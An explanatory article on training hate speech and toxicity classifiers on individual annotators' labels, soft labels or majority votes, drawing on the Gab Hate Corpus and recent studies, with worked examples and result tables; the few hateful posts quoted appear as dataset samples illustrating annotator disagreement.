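# Predicting individual annotators' labels instead of the majority vote in hate speech and toxicity classification

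## Harmful-content labels and the majority vote

Hate speech and toxicity classification is the task of automatically detecting hateful, offensive or toxic text, usually in posts or comments on social platforms. Platforms can use a classifier to remove posts or send doubtful ones to a human moderator. To train the classifier, people read thousands of posts and label each one, for example as "hateful" or "not hateful". A training program then adjusts the classifier until its output matches those labels as closely as possible.

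Annotators, the people who assign the labels, often disagree. The usual remedy is to take a majority vote on each post and treat the result as the correct label. Some researchers instead train a model to predict how each annotator would label a post, then either combine the predictions or keep them separate.

### How a dataset comes about

Dataset builders first choose posts. Harmful posts are rare in most random samples, so some builders search for known slurs, which brings in more hateful posts but misses hatred that uses other words. The builders then write guidelines that define terms such as hate speech, fix the list of permitted labels and recruit annotators. Basile (2020), in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it*, divides annotators into experts and the crowd, but admits to using "expert" loosely. The term covers scholars of the subject, victims of hate speech, activists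 and, quite often, the researchers' own students and friends. The crowd consists of paid workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where builders can find many people at a reasonable price but know little about them.

Several annotators, often three to five, label each post independently. The dataset's builders measure how far the annotators agree and then merge their labels, most often by majority vote. Some builders ask an expert to settle disputed posts, and others have the annotators discuss them until they agree on one label. The merged dataset, called the "gold standard", is then treated as the truth in both training and testing. In their survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) object to both measuring agreement and merging labels, because both steps presuppose that each text has a single identifiable interpretation.

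### The annotation matrix

Before the labels are merged, they form a table with one row for each post and one column for each annotator. A cell contains 1 if the annotator called the post hateful, 0 if not, and is empty if the annotator never saw the post. Here is an invented example with four posts and five annotators, A to E.

| Post | A | B | C | D | E | Soft label (share "hateful") | Majority label |
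|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | | 0 | | 0.67 | hateful |
| 2 | | 1 | 0 | | 0 | 0.33 | not hateful |
| 3 | 0 | | 0 | 0 | | 0.00 | not hateful |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | none (tie) |

Each 1 or 0 is an individual label. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, write the matrix as Y and the label that annotator j gave to post i as y_ij. If n_i annotators labelled post i and k_i of them chose "hateful", the post's soft label is k_i/n_i for "hateful" and 1 − k_i/n_i for "not hateful". The majority label is "hateful" when k_i/n_i is above one half and "not hateful" when it is below.

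For post 1 that gives 2/3, so the majority label is "hateful", although D disagreed. Post 4 has no majority, so the builders need a rule for such cases. An odd number of annotators per post avoids the problem when there are only two labels. Published definitions can overlook ties. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) defines the majority label as the one chosen by at least half of a post's annotators, but both labels meet that condition in an even split.

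Each row contains information about a post, and each column contains information about a person. B labeled all three posts they saw "hateful", and D labeled all three they saw "not hateful". Both labeled posts 1 and 4, and they disagreed each time. B may have a lower threshold for hatefulness than D, or one of them may have been careless, since annotators can be inconsistent with themselves. Either way, nobody could reconstruct this pattern from the table's two right-hand columns.

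According to Basile, expert annotators usually label every item, so the matrix of annotators and items is complete, while crowd workers label unpredictable and uneven portions of the data. The datasets surveyed by Frenda and colleagues vary widely in their numbers of annotators and items. Three annotators labelled the 943 Arabic tweets in ArMIS, a corpus on misogyny. Another dataset has 17,280 annotators and about 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan.

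### The Gab Hate Corpus

The Gab Hate Corpus comes up repeatedly in research on individual labels. Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*. It contains 27,665 posts from gab.com, a social network popular with the far right, and at least three annotators labelled each post for "hate-based rhetoric". The definition draws on law, earlier labelling schemes, psychology and sociology. It counts a post as hateful if the post dehumanises people, attacks their dignity, derogates them, incites violence or supports a hateful ideology such as white supremacy.

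Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues report that 18 annotators produced 86,529 labels for the dataset's 27,665 posts. The average is 3.13 labels per post with a standard deviation of 0.39, so nearly every post has three labels or a few more. A complete matrix would have 27,665 × 18 = 497,970 cells. About 17 per cent of them contain a label, which makes the real matrix far sparser than the invented one above.

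The eighteen annotators had very unequal workloads. They labelled 4,807 posts each on average, with a standard deviation of 3,185, so there is much more data for learning some annotators' habits than others'. The average is still high compared with crowdsourced datasets, where thousands of workers may each label a small number of posts.

With three labels per post, a soft label can take only four values: 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues print several example posts. Two thirds of annotators called "They should force the 'refugees' to wear this crap" hateful, one third called "Agreed. Traitors deserve to be shot. PERIOD." hateful, and all of them called "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" hateful. These shares are rough estimates of what a larger group would say. If one annotator had chosen differently, the share would have moved by 0.33, and the majority label for either of the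 first two posts could have changed.

### Three things a model can predict

For a post that no annotator has seen, a model can predict the majority label and output "hateful". It can also predict the distribution of labels (the soft label) and output "0.67 hateful, 0.33 not hateful". Or it can predict the label of a particular annotator, identified by an anonymous ID, and output "hateful" for B and "not hateful" for D. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) adds the label of a group of annotators, such as those of one age or gender, which researchers obtain by pooling its members' labels.

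A reader can calculate the predicted share and the predicted vote from separate predictions for annotators A to E, but can't work out who would be on which side from the predicted share alone.

To say how good the predictions are, researchers compare them with an answer key, and three measures recur:

- Precision is the share of the items the model labelled "hateful" that are also "hateful" in the answer key.
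- Recall is the share of the items that are "hateful" in the answer key that the model also labelled "hateful".
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

All three run from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply them by 100.

Scores for different targets are not comparable because the target determines what counts as an item. Suppose a model outputs exactly the majority labels for posts 1 to 3 of the invented matrix. Scored against the majority labels, it makes no mistakes, so its F1 is 1. The same output can also be scored against the nine individual labels. The model's "hateful" for post 1 then counts as a prediction for each of A, B and D, and is right for A and B, so precision is 2/3. Three of the nine labels are "hateful" (A and B on post 1, B on post 2), and the model matches two of them, so recall is also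 2/3 and F1 is 0.67.

The same thing happens with real data, and the gap can go the other way. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model with a separate output for each of the eighteen Gab annotators. Its F1 was 59.5 when they scored the majority vote of its predictions against the majority labels, and 63.2 when they scored its individual predictions against the individual labels. They call these "different tasks, and not directly comparable". The higher score doesn't show that the model predicts individuals better than majorities, or that it beats another model tested only on majority labels.

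A fair comparison scores both models against the same labels. Researchers can use the majority labels and take a majority vote of the individual predictions. They can also use the individual labels and treat the majority model's single output as its prediction for every annotator, as in the worked example.

Predicted distributions need different measures because precision and recall, as Xu and Jurgens point out, assume one correct label per item. Researchers measure the distance between the predicted and observed shares. For post 1, a prediction of 0.60 hateful is off by 0.07 and a prediction of 0.95 is off by 0.28, but both would count as correct if only the majority label were scored.

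### Where perspectivism came from

For a long time researchers treated disagreement between annotators mainly as error. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how often each annotator is wrong and uses those estimates to infer the most likely true label. Many later methods build on it. In 2011 Cecilia Ovesdotter Alm argued that a real "ground truth" is neither possible nor essential for subjective language tasks. In the following years Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty criticized the assumption of a single truth in crowdsourced labels generally.

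Basile applied the argument to abusive language. When annotators disagree about whether a word is a noun or a verb, he reasoned, one of them has usually made a mistake or read the rules differently. But annotators who disagree about whether a post is offensive may be offended by different things, and in that case "all the opinions of the annotators are correct". He therefore argued that dataset builders should always publish the individual labels, and that researchers should test models of highly subjective phenomena against those labels instead of merged ones.

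In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) proposed the name "data perspectivism" and distinguished a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, researchers collect many labels for each post but may still reduce them to one before training. The strong form, which includes predicting individual annotators' labels, keeps all the labels through training or testing.

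Basile and colleagues apply the idea beyond matters of taste. One of their examples is the grading of ovarian cancer slides, where agreement between raters had a kappa of only 0.25 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). I think this example both supports and weakens their case, since a cancer grade is not a matter of opinion in the way an insult is.

Low agreement can come from a task's difficulty as well as its subjectivity. One suggestion for difficult tasks is to give more weight to the most reliable raters. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels and "error" for such things as slips of attention. She avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the differing views cannot all be valid.

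Whether perspectivism suits a dataset also depends on what the labels are for. In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished between prescriptive annotation, where a dataset's builders want all annotators to apply one written policy, and descriptive annotation, where they want to record what different people believe. Under a prescriptive scheme, the builders have good reason to discourage personal judgement. Frenda and colleagues treat perspectivism as a descriptive approach.

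### Why few datasets include annotator IDs

To predict an annotator's labels, a researcher has to know which labels came from the same person. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail in the data that dataset builders release. Most commonly, builders publish only the merged label. Some publish the share of annotators behind each label, which is enough to train a model on soft labels but doesn't show who chose which label. Others, including the builders of the Gab Hate Corpus, publish every individual label with an anonymous annotator ID, and a few add information such as the annotators' age, gender or race.

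Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trace much of the scarcity to the habit of treating crowd workers as interchangeable. A dataset builder who thinks of annotators this way has no reason to record who gave each label, or to collect enough labels from each person to study them individually. Collecting many labels per person on a crowdsourcing platform is also expensive.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle. A model of one annotator captures that person's preferences and biases, and annotators may not want to be linked to their judgements of hate speech. The risk depends partly on the number of annotators. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues still recommend releasing individual labels where feasible, anonymized and with the annotators' consent.

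More datasets now include information about their annotators. Frenda and colleagues found in 2024 that only a few of the datasets they surveyed did so. Two years later, Xu and Jurgens listed 24 datasets with annotators' identities or social backgrounds, about half of which concern hateful, offensive or toxic language.

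## What a majority vote discards and what other training labels keep

A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was or who voted which way. A count of the labels would show the margin, but only annotator IDs would show who cast each vote. Experiments that compare an annotator-level model with a majority-vote model usually add both kinds of information at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a difference in performance.

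### The argument against majority labels

In most crowdsourced datasets, different people label different posts. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe how this can produce contradictory labels for two very similar sentences that contain the same phrase. If most of the first sentence's annotators find the phrase offensive and most of the second's do not, the majority vote labels the first sentence hate speech and the second harmless. The labels differ only because different people annotated each sentence, and every annotator may have been consistent.

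Identical comments can get different majority labels if different annotators judge them, but not if the panel is fixed and each annotator is consistent. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) used a fixed panel for each dialect. It collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and the same three native speakers judged every comment in a given dialect for sexism.

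Even with a fixed panel, a narrow vote and a unanimous one produce the same label. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied Instagram comments that five crowd workers had graded as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. All five chose the same grade for only 392 of 9,553 comments, or 4.1 per cent. For another 20.4 per cent, no grade had more than two votes, so most of the annotators had not chosen the "majority" label. These figures overstate disagreement about whether a comment is harmful, because the researchers had excluded 95,308 comments that fewer than three workers considered cyberbullying, and because people who agree that a comment is bullying can still grade it differently.

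Classifiers make most of their mistakes on close votes. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) trained a simple word-frequency model to detect toxic comments, and its error rate was 5.3 per cent. When they weighted each comment by how lopsided its vote had been, the error rate fell to 1.8 per cent. This makes the size of the margin useful for judging a classifier's errors. They also tried using the same weights in training, so that clear cases counted for more than borderline ones, as well as several variants, but the benefit was inconsistent.

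A majority vote also discards patterns in each annotator's labels. Someone who labels every use of a certain slur hateful, even between friends, is following a rule that a model could learn. After a three-person vote, that person's "hateful" label remains only where at least one other annotator agreed. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues object that majority voting treats an annotator's judgements of different posts as independent, when they are correlated.

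If only a few annotators follow such a rule, the majority will nearly always outvote them. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem, in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. In a 2019 study by Patton and colleagues, annotators from communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. Crowdsourcing platforms have few such people, so a majority vote would usually overrule them. A vote also overrules people who were careless or misread the post, which is its main advantage.

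### What happens with a panel of three

A small calculation shows how these problems interact. Suppose a share p of the annotator pool considers a certain phrase harmful, and three people drawn at random label each post that contains it. All three object with probability p³, and exactly two object with probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority label is therefore "harmful" with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

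| Share of the pool that objects (p) | Panel of three marks the post harmful | Panel of five marks the post harmful | Two identical posts get opposite labels (panels of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 15.6% | 10.4% | 26% |
| 0.40 | 35.2% | 31.7% | 46% |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50% |

At p = 0.4, most of the pool finds the phrase acceptable, yet about a third of the posts containing it get a "harmful" label, and two identical posts have a 46 per cent chance of getting opposite labels. At p = 0.1, the labels are much more consistent, but they almost never reflect the minority's view. In 1,000 such posts, the annotators would cast about 300 "harmful" votes, but only 28 posts would get a "harmful" label.

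Larger panels reduce the inconsistency but make the outvoting worse, as the third column shows. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, used a different merging rule, counting an emotion as present if any annotator had chosen it. With a panel of three, that rule would make the minority visible again, marking 27 per cent of posts as harmful at p = 0.1. But it would also mark 78 per cent as harmful at p = 0.4, even though most of the pool accepts the phrase.

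The calculation assumes that dataset builders draw annotators independently from a large pool, that each person always reacts to the phrase in the same way, and that the posts don't differ in any other relevant way. Real datasets depart from all three assumptions. The Gab Hate Corpus, for instance, has only 18 annotators. If two of them objected to a phrase and everyone labelled the same number of posts, a panel of three would include both objectors 2.0 per cent of the time. If the same share of a large pool objected, a panel would include at least two objectors 3.4 per cent of the time.

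Given enough posts with the phrase, a classifier trained on majority labels will still learn the answer most of the pool would give, because 3p² − 2p³ is above one half exactly when p is. The contradictory labels only mean that it needs more posts. When p differs from one half by a small amount d, the rate of "harmful" majority labels differs from one half by 1.5d, with a variance of 0.25 per post. The average of the three individual labels differs by d, with a variance of 0.25/3. Relative to the noise, the majority signal is weaker, so the classifier needs about a third more posts than it would with individual labels to detect which way the pool leans. A classifier that has to output a single verdict would therefore probably gain something from the individual labels, but not much.

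A model that fits the majority labels perfectly will predict a probability of 0.35 where 40 per cent of people object and 0.03 where 10 per cent do.

### Soft labels and repeated labels

Researchers can avoid this distortion with either of two nearly identical methods, neither of which requires knowing anything about who voted. They can train on each post's soft label, or treat every individual label as a separate training example, which Kurniawan and colleagues call repeated labelling.

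Let q be the model's predicted probability that a post is hateful. During training, a program adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the prediction fits the target. With a majority label the usual loss is −log q if the label is "hateful" and −log(1 − q) if it is not. With a soft label, where s is the share of annotators who chose "hateful", the loss is the cross-entropy

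L = −[s log q + (1 − s) log(1 − q)].

For any number of labels, with p_c as the share of annotators who chose label c and q_c as the model's probability for it, the cross-entropy is H(p, q) = −Σ p_c log q_c. Some researchers minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which is Σ p_c log(p_c/q_c). As Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, point out, the two are related by

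H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p) is the entropy of the annotators' votes, a measure of how divided they were. The model has no influence on H(p), so either loss leads to the same adjustments. Singh and colleagues go on to argue that KL in the opposite direction, KL(q‖p), would be lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most common label. That is a mistake. KL in either direction is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, so the direction matters only if the model is unable to match the votes.

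With repeated labelling, a post that k of n annotators called hateful appears n times, k times with the label "hateful" and n − k times with "not hateful". Its total loss is

−[k log q + (n − k) log(1 − q)] = n × L.

This is the soft-label loss multiplied by the number of votes. Here are the values for post 1 of the invented matrix, which two of three annotators called hateful, using natural logarithms:

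| Prediction q | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label | Total loss with repeated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 2.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.54 | 4.63 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches certainty. With the other two targets, the loss is lowest when the prediction is 0.67, the actual share, and rises steeply above that.

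Repeated labelling still differs from soft-label training in two ways. It gives more weight to posts with more labels, which hardly matters in a dataset like the Gab Hate Corpus, where posts have nearly equal numbers of labels. It also presents the votes one at a time, which makes each adjustment to the model noisier and the training set several times larger. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) examined a variant that takes less compute and draws one of a post's votes at random for each pass through the data. They proved that its expected loss equals the soft-label cross-entropy. The random draw adds variance of 1 − Σ p_c² to the adjustments, which is zero for a unanimous post and 4/9 for a two-to-one split.

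In experiments on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with many human labels each, random draws and soft labels performed equally well when the full set of votes was available. With only five votes per image, random draws did slightly better, with a loss of 0.560 against 0.586. The advantage appeared in all five pairs of training runs, but five pairs are too few for it to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If it holds for text, it would matter for hate speech data, which usually have about as few labels per post.

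### Simple methods against more complex ones

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 training methods on six datasets. Three concern harmful content: about 1,000 tweets about Brexit with six hate speech labels each, about 10,000 tweets with five offensiveness labels each, and ArMIS, the small Arabic corpus on misogyny. The others cover logical inference between sentences, moral sentiment, and descriptions of legal problems that practising lawyers sorted into areas of law. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model of about 100 million parameters on every dataset, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on all the English ones.

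They used six measures. Two, accuracy and macro F1 (the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores), treat the majority label as the correct answer. The other four, which include "soft" versions of accuracy and F1, compare the predicted share for each label with the share of annotators who chose it.

Repeated labels and soft labels each clearly beat majority labels in 68 of 78 settings, where a setting is one combination of dataset, model and measure. Averaged over all settings, repeated labels ranked first and soft labels second. More elaborate methods, such as training directly on the evaluation measures, did worse. Two versions of an annotator ensemble, which use annotator IDs to train a separate output for each person, ranked fourth and fifth.

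The two lowest-ranked methods also used the individual labels, but not the number of annotators who chose each one. One included each distinct label once, so a four-to-one vote looked the same as a three-to-two vote. The other trained only on the label that the model already rated most probable. Recording how many annotators disagreed, and not just that some did, seems to matter.

Repeated labels tended to do better than soft labels with Llama 3. Kurniawan and colleagues trained the soft-label models for the same number of steps and saw no improvement, so longer training isn't the reason. They suspect that a large model benefits from training on the votes one at a time, but they didn't test this.

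Both methods did somewhat worse on harmful content than the headline figure suggests, because most of the exceptions, which the paper lists in its footnotes, fall there. On the hate speech, offensiveness and misogyny data, repeated labels and soft labels each clearly beat majority labels in 22 of 30 settings, compared with 46 of 48 on the other datasets. When models were scored against the majority label, repeated labels clearly won in only 5 of 10 harmful-content settings and soft labels in 4 of 10. For each method, two of the settings without a clear win used ArMIS, which has fewer than 1,000 tweets and gives results that vary a lot from run to run, and the rest all involved Llama 3.

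The researchers also asked lawyers to choose between two methods' outputs on the legal data, and collected about 1,200 choices. For Llama 3, their choices ranked soft labels first of 13 methods, majority labels fourth and repeated labels eighth. For the smaller model, soft labels ranked fifth, repeated labels sixth and majority labels eighth. The lawyers thus agreed with the automatic measures about soft labels, but much less about repeated labels.

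### Accuracy and calibration

Calibration here means how well the predicted share for each label matches the share of annotators who chose it. Most recent studies find that soft labels improve calibration much more reliably than they improve accuracy.

Singh and colleagues trained identical classifiers on majority labels and on soft labels, ten times each:

| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL to annotators, majority labels | KL to annotators, soft labels |
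|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Ambiguous photographs | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Accuracy improved significantly only on the inference data, which have 100 labels per item. KL divergence fell on all three datasets, by 13, 16 and 32 per cent, an average of about 20 per cent, although the abstract gives the average as 32. Politeness is the task most similar to toxicity, and the only benefit on that task was better calibration.

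*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) found similar results with tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. Switching from hard to soft labels, both based on the annotators' confidence ratings, raised macro F1 from 73.1 to 73.7 and reduced calibration error from 0.198 to 0.107. The test set contained only tweets on which the annotators agreed, so the improvement wasn't confined to contested cases.

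Some of the accuracy gains reported for soft labels, which record the distribution of annotators' votes, may come from corrected mistakes, because researchers collect more votes to get a distribution and the new votes can correct errors in the original labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects by collecting about six new labels for each of a set of digit images and training models on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. For contested images in a computer-generated set, the new majority labels added 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points of accuracy, and soft labels added another 4.4 to 6.3.

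The calibration of their most capable model improved more. On the contested images, its KL divergence fell from 0.905 with majority labels to 0.479 with soft labels, and on the unanimous images it hardly changed. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming the same holds for language, where people disagree for reasons other than blurry handwriting.

The evidence for soft labels is weaker on harmful content. In the Arabic sexism data, Bazaid and Zubiaga found that soft labels left macro F1 roughly unchanged. Predictions moved closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones, and the models still couldn't reliably tell which comments were contested. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports no significant gain from soft labels on any group of disputed posts in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and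 colleagues, 2025) reports a large gain on the Gab Hate Corpus, where one model's macro F1 rose from 47.8 to 71.0. However, a model that never output "hateful" would also score 47.8 there, so the gain was measured against a baseline that had learned nothing useful.

If calibration is the main benefit, there may be a simpler way to get it. Bisharat and colleagues trained models on majority labels, then adjusted only their output probabilities. On three datasets, covering cyberbullying severity, abuse and irony, this produced most of the improvement in matching the annotators' distribution. Training on the distributions from the start added a little more.

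With the panel of three, a perfectly fitted majority model outputs 0.352 when 40 per cent of the pool objects and 0.028 when 10 per cent does. These outputs are too extreme but in the right order, which suggests why such a repair can work. The standard repair, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number, where the raw score for a probability q is log(q/(1 − q)). Dividing the raw scores by 1.55 changes 0.352 to 0.40 and 0.028 to 0.09, close to the true shares. Majority labels don't record how the vote split on each post, but the share who object can largely be worked out from many similar posts.

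A shared model predicts one distribution of labels per post, whoever is reading it, so the distribution doesn't show who objected. Bisharat and colleagues tested their approach on irony data that include the annotators' gender. Models that predicted the distribution matched both men's and women's judgements better than majority-trained models did, but the gap in performance between the two groups stayed the same. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* that training methods that keep the variation in labels made models fairer only under certain configurations.

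### Testing whether annotator identity helps

If a model with a separate output for each annotator beats a classifier trained on majority labels, that doesn't show that knowing the annotator helped. The model also trained on every label instead of one per post, and it combined several outputs, which can make predictions steadier whatever those outputs represent. Training on soft or repeated labels uses no annotator IDs, and it often beats training on majority labels too.

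In *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, Xu, Theune and Braun (2024) compared a soft-label model with an ensemble of separately trained models. The soft-label model had the lower cross-entropy on a hate speech dataset with anonymous annotators (0.76 against 0.97), but the ensemble did better on a dataset of abusive conversations with identified annotators (0.68 against 0.98). These results can't separate the effect of annotator IDs from the effect of averaging the ensemble's eight models. The second dataset had only 2,501 training examples, and Xu and colleagues note that the soft-label model overfitted, while averaging may have protected the ensemble.

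A fair test of whether annotator identities help needs a control trained on all the same labels without the identities. The simplest control is a soft-label or repeated-label model with the same encoder, the same training and test posts, and equally careful tuning. A stricter one also keeps the separate outputs but shuffles the IDs among each post's annotators before training. This preserves each post's votes and the model's size but breaks the link between annotators and their labeling habits. If the model does just as well with shuffled IDs, its advantage didn't come from knowing who gave each label.

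By this standard, the comparison of 14 methods by Kurniawan and colleagues is evidence against keeping track of who gave each label, since both annotator ensembles ranked below the two simple methods. But all six of their measures compare a pooled prediction with pooled labels. A model could predict individuals well and still score no better on these measures, because averaging the predictions removes the differences between people.

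When a model is scored against individual labels, knowing who the annotator is can improve its score. A model without annotator IDs can't match both sides of a split vote. In the invented matrix from the previous section, it could match at most two labels on post 1, two on post 2, three on post 3 and two on post 4, or 9 of 13. A model that gets 10 right must therefore have used information about the annotators. A model that gets 8 right may also have used it, but only a comparison with the control would show whether it did.

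## A separate output for each annotator

The most direct way to make a model's predictions depend on the annotator is to give each annotator a separate output. Xu and Jurgens trace the idea to Cohn and Specia, who in 2013 treated predicting each annotator's labels as a separate but related task, and to Guan and colleagues, who in 2018 gave each annotator an output layer in a neural network. In 2021 Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared three ways of building such a model on hate speech and emotion data. Several later studies use one of the three as a baseline.

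### The three designs

All three start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns a post into a list of 768 numbers, and an output layer turns those numbers into a label. The baseline in the 2021 study was an ordinary classifier with one output layer, trained on majority labels. The alternatives all learn from individual labels:

- The ensemble has a complete copy of the classifier for each annotator. The Gab Hate Corpus has 18 annotators, so this means 18 copies of BERT, each trained on one person's labels.
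- The multi-label model has one BERT and one output layer with 18 outputs. Each output passes through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- The multi-task model has one BERT, the shared encoder, and 18 small output layers, the annotator heads. Each head produces a score for "hateful" and a score for "not hateful", and a softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

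A head is much smaller than the encoder. It has 2 × 768 weights and two constants, or 1,538 parameters, so 18 heads have 27,684. BERT has about 110 million, and an ensemble of 18 copies has about two billion. In the ensemble, an annotator who labelled few posts has a whole network trained only on those posts. In the other two designs, every annotator's labels help to train the encoder, and only the last step depends on one person's data.

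### One training step

With two labels, only the difference between a head's two scores matters, so a single score is enough to describe it. Let h_i be the encoder's 768 numbers for post i, w_j the weights of annotator j's head and b_j its constant. The head's probability that j would call the post hateful is

q_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_j·h_i + b_j)).

All the heads produce a probability for every post, but most annotators never labelled it. The training program therefore adds up the loss only over A_i, the annotators who did:

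L_i = −Σ_{j in A_i} [y_ij log q_ij + (1 − y_ij) log(1 − q_ij)].

Annotators A, B and D labeled post 1 of the invented matrix. Suppose the five heads start with the probabilities below. The last column is y − q, which gives the direction and strength of each label's effect on its head's score.

| Annotator | Label | Head's probability | Loss | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.70 | 0.36 | +0.30 |
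| B | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | +0.20 |
| C | none | 0.45 | none | none |
| D | 0 | 0.60 | 0.92 | −0.60 |
| E | none | 0.40 | none | none |

The total loss is 1.50. The program now slightly adjusts the heads of A, B and D and leaves those of C and E unchanged. It also adjusts the encoder, using the error signals from all three adjusted heads together, each multiplied by the weights of its head.

Suppose the heads have identical weights and differ only in their constants, as they would if the annotators found the same things hateful but set different thresholds for applying the label. The upward pushes total 0.50 and the downward push is 0.60, so they nearly cancel and the encoder barely changes. A's and B's constants rise, and D's falls. The encoder therefore learns what the annotators have in common, leaving their differences to the heads. Predictions for C and E benefit from the shared encoder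 even on posts those two never saw.

For a new post, each head outputs "hateful" if its probability is above one half. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then take a majority vote over all 18 heads, because the model's input doesn't include which annotators would have labelled the post.

Because of this final vote, the usual test slightly understates the heads' accuracy. Suppose six of the 18 Gab annotators would call a certain post hateful, and the heads predict all 18 people perfectly. The final vote is then 12 to 6 for "not hateful". But the majority label comes from about three people, and a panel of three drawn at random would include at least two of the six 24.5 per cent of the time. In those cases the label would be "hateful", and the heads' vote would count as wrong even though every prediction was right.

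### Results on the Gab Hate Corpus

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues split the posts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating the parts so that each was used once for testing. They repeated this whole procedure five times. The table shows the average scores for the hateful class, multiplied by 100, and the training time on four fifths of the data.

| Model | Precision, majority labels | Recall, majority labels | F1, majority labels | F1, individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
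|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | not tested | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 66.0 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Annotator heads | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The heads beat the baseline by 2.2 points of F1 on majority labels and took less than two extra minutes to train. Their score also varied less between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.2 against 1.2. The ensemble took almost eight times as long as the baseline and did worst, presumably because some copies of BERT had little training data.

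The heads' advantage over the multi-label model is harder to explain. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point to the layer they fine-tuned for each annotator. But a softmax over two scores is the same as a sigmoid of their difference, so with two labels the two designs can represent the same predictions. In both, only an annotator's own labels adjust that annotator's output weights. The 2.6-point gap probably comes from a training detail, such as how fast the output weights change, and might not appear in another implementation.

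The gain over the baseline came from precision, which rose from 49.5 to 59.0, while recall fell from 68.8 to 60.0. The heads and the baseline gave different answers on 1,945 of the 27,665 posts. The percentages in the study's error analysis come to these counts:

| Majority label | Heads right, baseline wrong | Baseline right, heads wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 1,127 | 237 |
| Hateful | 147 | 434 |

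The heads raised 890 fewer false alarms than the baseline but missed 287 more hateful posts. Most of the false alarms they avoided were posts containing slurs or the names of social groups, which the baseline readily classified as hateful.

This trade-off would suit a platform that cares more about avoiding wrongful removals than about catching as much hatred as possible. The baseline could have made a similar trade-off without any heads by labeling a post hateful only when the predicted probability of hate was well above one half. Because the study tested each model at only one threshold, it does not show whether the heads are better at separating hateful posts from harmless ones or mainly make the model less likely to label a post hateful.

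The individual-label column has no baseline score to set beside the heads' 63.2, and the study had no control without annotator identities.

### Heads with almost nothing to learn from

The same researchers tested the heads on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that 82 annotators labeled for emotion. They treated anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise as separate yes-or-no tasks and scored the models against majority labels.

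| Emotion | Baseline F1, all 82 annotators | Heads F1, all 82 annotators | Baseline F1, 53 annotators | Heads F1, 53 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 40.4 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 42.8 |
| Disgust | 38.8 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 35.8 |
| Fear | 59.0 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
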